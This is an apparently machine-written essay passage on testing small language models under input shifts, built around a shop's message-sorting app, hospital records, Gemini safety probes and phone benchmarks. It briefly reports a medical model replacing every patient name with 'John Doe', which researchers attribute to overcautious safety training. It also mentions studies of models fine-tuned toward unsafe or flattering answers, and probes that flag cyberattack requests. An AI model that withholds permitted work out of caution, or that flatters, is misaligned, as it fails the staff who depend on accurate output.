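If 60% of the shop's messages are clean, 23% have typos, 10% have quoted conversations, 5% contain two requests and 2% are in French, the model will sort about 90% of them correctly. On the worst version, it sorts 80% correctly. The average better predicts how many mistakes staff will have to correct. It is also more stable, and a tester can't lower it much by adding one bizarre variant.

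An average score can hide how well the model works for a particular customer. Someone who always writes in French depends on its performance in French, and someone with a long dispute depends on its performance on quoted conversations. The mix of messages can also change after release, which can change the average. Judging the model by its worst-case score protects these customers, and is sensible wherever mistakes have serious consequences, as with safety reports.

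Worst-case scores fall as a suite adds more versions of each message. If a model has an independent 95% chance of handling each version, it will get all five of five versions right for 77% of messages, but all 20 of 20 for only 36%. The lowest of many scores is also partly bad luck. With 18 equally hard versions and 300 messages, the lowest score would typically be about 3 points below the true score if the errors were independent. One solution is to use half of the messages to find the worst version and the other half to measure its score. Testers should always report how many versions they tried.

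For the shop, I would set one minimum for the average weighted by expected use and another for safety reports in their worst version.

#### Drafted replies

Replies are harder to score than labels because many different replies can be good. If another language model grades them, the choice of grader can affect the scores more than anything else. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings for chatbot answers, differences between three grading models accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 17%. Using three graders and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by about half at nine times the cost. Adding many more wordings and repeats hardly helped.

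A developer can also use the test by Rauba and colleagues to check whether a shift changes the replies, without deciding which ones are good. But a reply can change in meaning and still be right. The test also needs a correction when there are many shifts, because with 18 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%.

### Is the model brittle, or the scoring?

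Some reported brittleness comes from scoring programs that reject right answers in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. With the usual automatic scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the right one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

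Rankings also became steadier, with the average correlation between the rankings of four downloadable models under different instructions rising from about 0.3 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, automatic scoring was about as steady as the judge because the program treated different ways of writing the same expression as equal. The problem is therefore rigid scoring, which automatic methods can avoid.

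This is strong evidence against some older claims of extreme sensitivity, but it doesn't remove the problem. Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions from each of the six sets, under all 12 versions. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some instructions and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 48%. They read these results as a sign of stability, which is fair for the average score because gains and losses largely cancel out. But a customer whose message falls among the 27% may still get a wrong answer that different instructions would have avoided. The experiment changed only the instructions and the answer format, so it can't show whether losses from typos or long inputs are artifacts.

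The shop's developer should score every answer twice, once strictly, as the app would parse it, and once leniently, for its meaning. If quoted conversations lower the strict score by 12 points and the lenient score by 3, most of the loss is a format problem. A tool that forces the output into one of the six labels might fix it in an afternoon. If both scores fall by 12 points, the model is misclassifying the messages.

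### Do tests predict failures in use?

Success on an easy test can be weak evidence of how well a model will do harder work with the same documents. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) reports an evaluation of six models at Lausanne University Hospital. The models had 8 to 24 billion parameters and could run on the hospital's own computers. They were given past patient records in French, without worked examples, and no patient's care depended on the models.

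The easiest task was to name the color of a purple dinosaur called Jackson, described in two sentences hidden in long discharge letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.998 out of 1 on this task, but 0.20 at finding names, dates and other identifying details in the records, and 0.21 at finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The best scores among the six models on those two tasks were 0.34 and 0.35. Doctors also rated the models' suggested diagnoses and treatments for ten neurology cases, and no model reached a "satisfied" rating on any criterion.

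Meditron3 8B, a medically tuned model, gave "John Doe" as the patient's name in every record, a failure that would have been hard to guess from a general test. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training taught it to avoid real names.

The study doesn't show that the models failed because they were small. It tested no large model on the same records, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 matched or beat the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small on both kinds of search. A much smaller and older kind of model, which the hospital had fine-tuned on about 3,000 of its own documents, scored 0.94 at finding identifying details. Its training and test records came from the same annotated collection, and any overlap would inflate its score. The overall scores also differ slightly from the plain averages of the published scores for each type of detail, which are 0.90 for the tuned model and 0.39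 for the best of the six. The gap is large either way, and it fits the pattern that training on matched data can make up for a model's small size on a narrow task.

Some of the samples were very small. Mistral Small invented nothing in 20 translated letters, but that result is compatible with inventions in up to 14% of letters. The researchers argue that ten cases are enough to reject a model that keeps making serious mistakes, but ten are far too few to approve a model.

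#### Longer inputs at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training inputs differed from production inputs mainly in length. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. Google wanted probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, but probes trained on short inputs did badly on the long ones that occur in production. Some designs average their signal over the whole input, so a short suspicious passage counts for less as the text around it grows.

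All the test data was deliberately different from the training data, and it included long inputs. Tests with only short inputs would not have revealed that the probes handled long ones poorly. A new probe design handled length better, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across other shifts. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a full language model reduced errors further. Probes are far simpler than even the smallest language models, so these results are relevant to test design but not to the effect of model size.

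#### Predictions without right answers

After release, the shop will have thousands of new messages but no correct labels for them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes estimating accuracy on such data from how often several models agree with each other. It starts from the line that underlies effective robustness,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}}) + b,$$

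where $\Phi^{-1}$ is a rescaling much like the logit. Among neural networks, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to fall along the same line. Since agreement requires no right answers, the developer can use it to find $a$ and $b$, then insert the model's clean accuracy. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.4$, for instance, a model with 92% accuracy on clean messages would have about 81% on the new ones.

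The method works only if the models make different mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested it with many fine-tuned copies of small language models, including GPT-2 Medium. On questions about Amazon reviews, the estimates were off by an average of 6.3% of the true score when the copies started with different random values in their final layer, 10.3% when they differed only in the order of their training data, and 16.2% when each trained on a different tenth of the data. Copies that are too similar agree even where they are wrong, so the developer would overestimate their accuracy.

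The method would probably fail for the same reason when the copies share a shortcut. If every copy had learned that "shore" questions always reverse the direction, as Andreakis and colleagues' model did, the copies would agree on the islands and all be wrong. Some shifts, such as tissue images from a new hospital, have no line. The agreement rates then show no line either, so the developer can tell not to trust the estimate.

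A fitted line can predict unwanted behavior, in addition to accuracy. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, then measured the same behavior in other subjects. A line fitted to four of the models typically explained 67% of the variation in the fifth model's unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in its flattery. For one pair of subjects, OLMo 3 7B followed a much flatter line than the other models, so a prediction for a new model can be far off.

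The most direct check is still to label some real messages. Suppose the suite predicts a 10% error rate for the shop's model, and staff label a random 200 messages each month. An error rate of 16% in one month would be almost three standard errors above the prediction, a strong sign that the suite lacks some shift that customers have introduced. The messages the model got wrong will often show what that shift is.

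### What a phone test set covers and omits

Most developers will start from a public test set. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* describes one of the most relevant, which gives equal weight to five existing tests chosen to represent what people do with models on phones.

| Test | Items | What it measures | Closest part of the shop's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 640 | Choosing and using software tools, or declining when none fits | Looking up an order |
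| IFBench | 294 | Following exact instructions, such as a word count | Giving the label in the right format |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | Recalling facts, and not guessing when unsure | Not inventing a return rule |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Graduate-level science | None |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Competition mathematics | None |

The set is right to test compressed models, count an unusable tool call as a failure, and include 240 tasks in which the correct response is to decline. But two fifths of the total score comes from science and mathematics questions that few people would ask a phone assistant. The tool tasks all come from the part of BFCL that its developers wrote, not the part that users contributed. The methodology describes no misspelled, reworded or lengthened versions of the same item, so the scores can't show how much a model's performance drops when the inputs shift.

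Four of the five tests run each question five times, which reduces random variation in the answers but not the error from having a limited number of questions. I estimate the standard error of a typical overall score at about 1 point, mostly because GPQA Diamond and IFBench have few questions. At the launch in August 2026, the four leading models scored between 61 and 63, so their order could easily be due to chance.

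Artificial Analysis did vary the time allowed for an answer, which matters on a phone because shop staff are unlikely to wait even a minute for a label. The results again show that testing under a single setting can mislead. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Nanbeige4.2-3B and LFM2.5-2.6B shared first place with 63. When each answer had to fit into one minute on an iPhone 17 Pro, Nanbeige4.2-3B fell to 18, LFM2.5-2.6B fell to 38, and Qwen3.5 9B fell from 61 to 14. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which had scored 58, took the lead with 47.

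Other phone tests have similar gaps. MLCommons (2026), an industry group, takes the language tasks in MLPerf Mobile v6.0 from TinyMMLU and IFEval, which are also general-purpose tests. Liquid AI acknowledges that its quality tests don't fully cover agent work or tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Artificial Analysis plans to look into tests built specifically for small models and phones.

The shop's developer can use such a set to find three or four models that fit on the phone and answer quickly enough, then choose between them by testing them on the shop's own messages. The separate scores are more useful than the total. LFM2.5-2.6B and Nanbeige4.2-3B tied overall, but on the factual questions each didn't get right, LFM2.5-2.6B avoided giving a wrong answer 79% of the time and Nanbeige4.2-3B 33%. That difference could determine the choice for a shop that would rather send no reply than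 promise a refund it doesn't offer.
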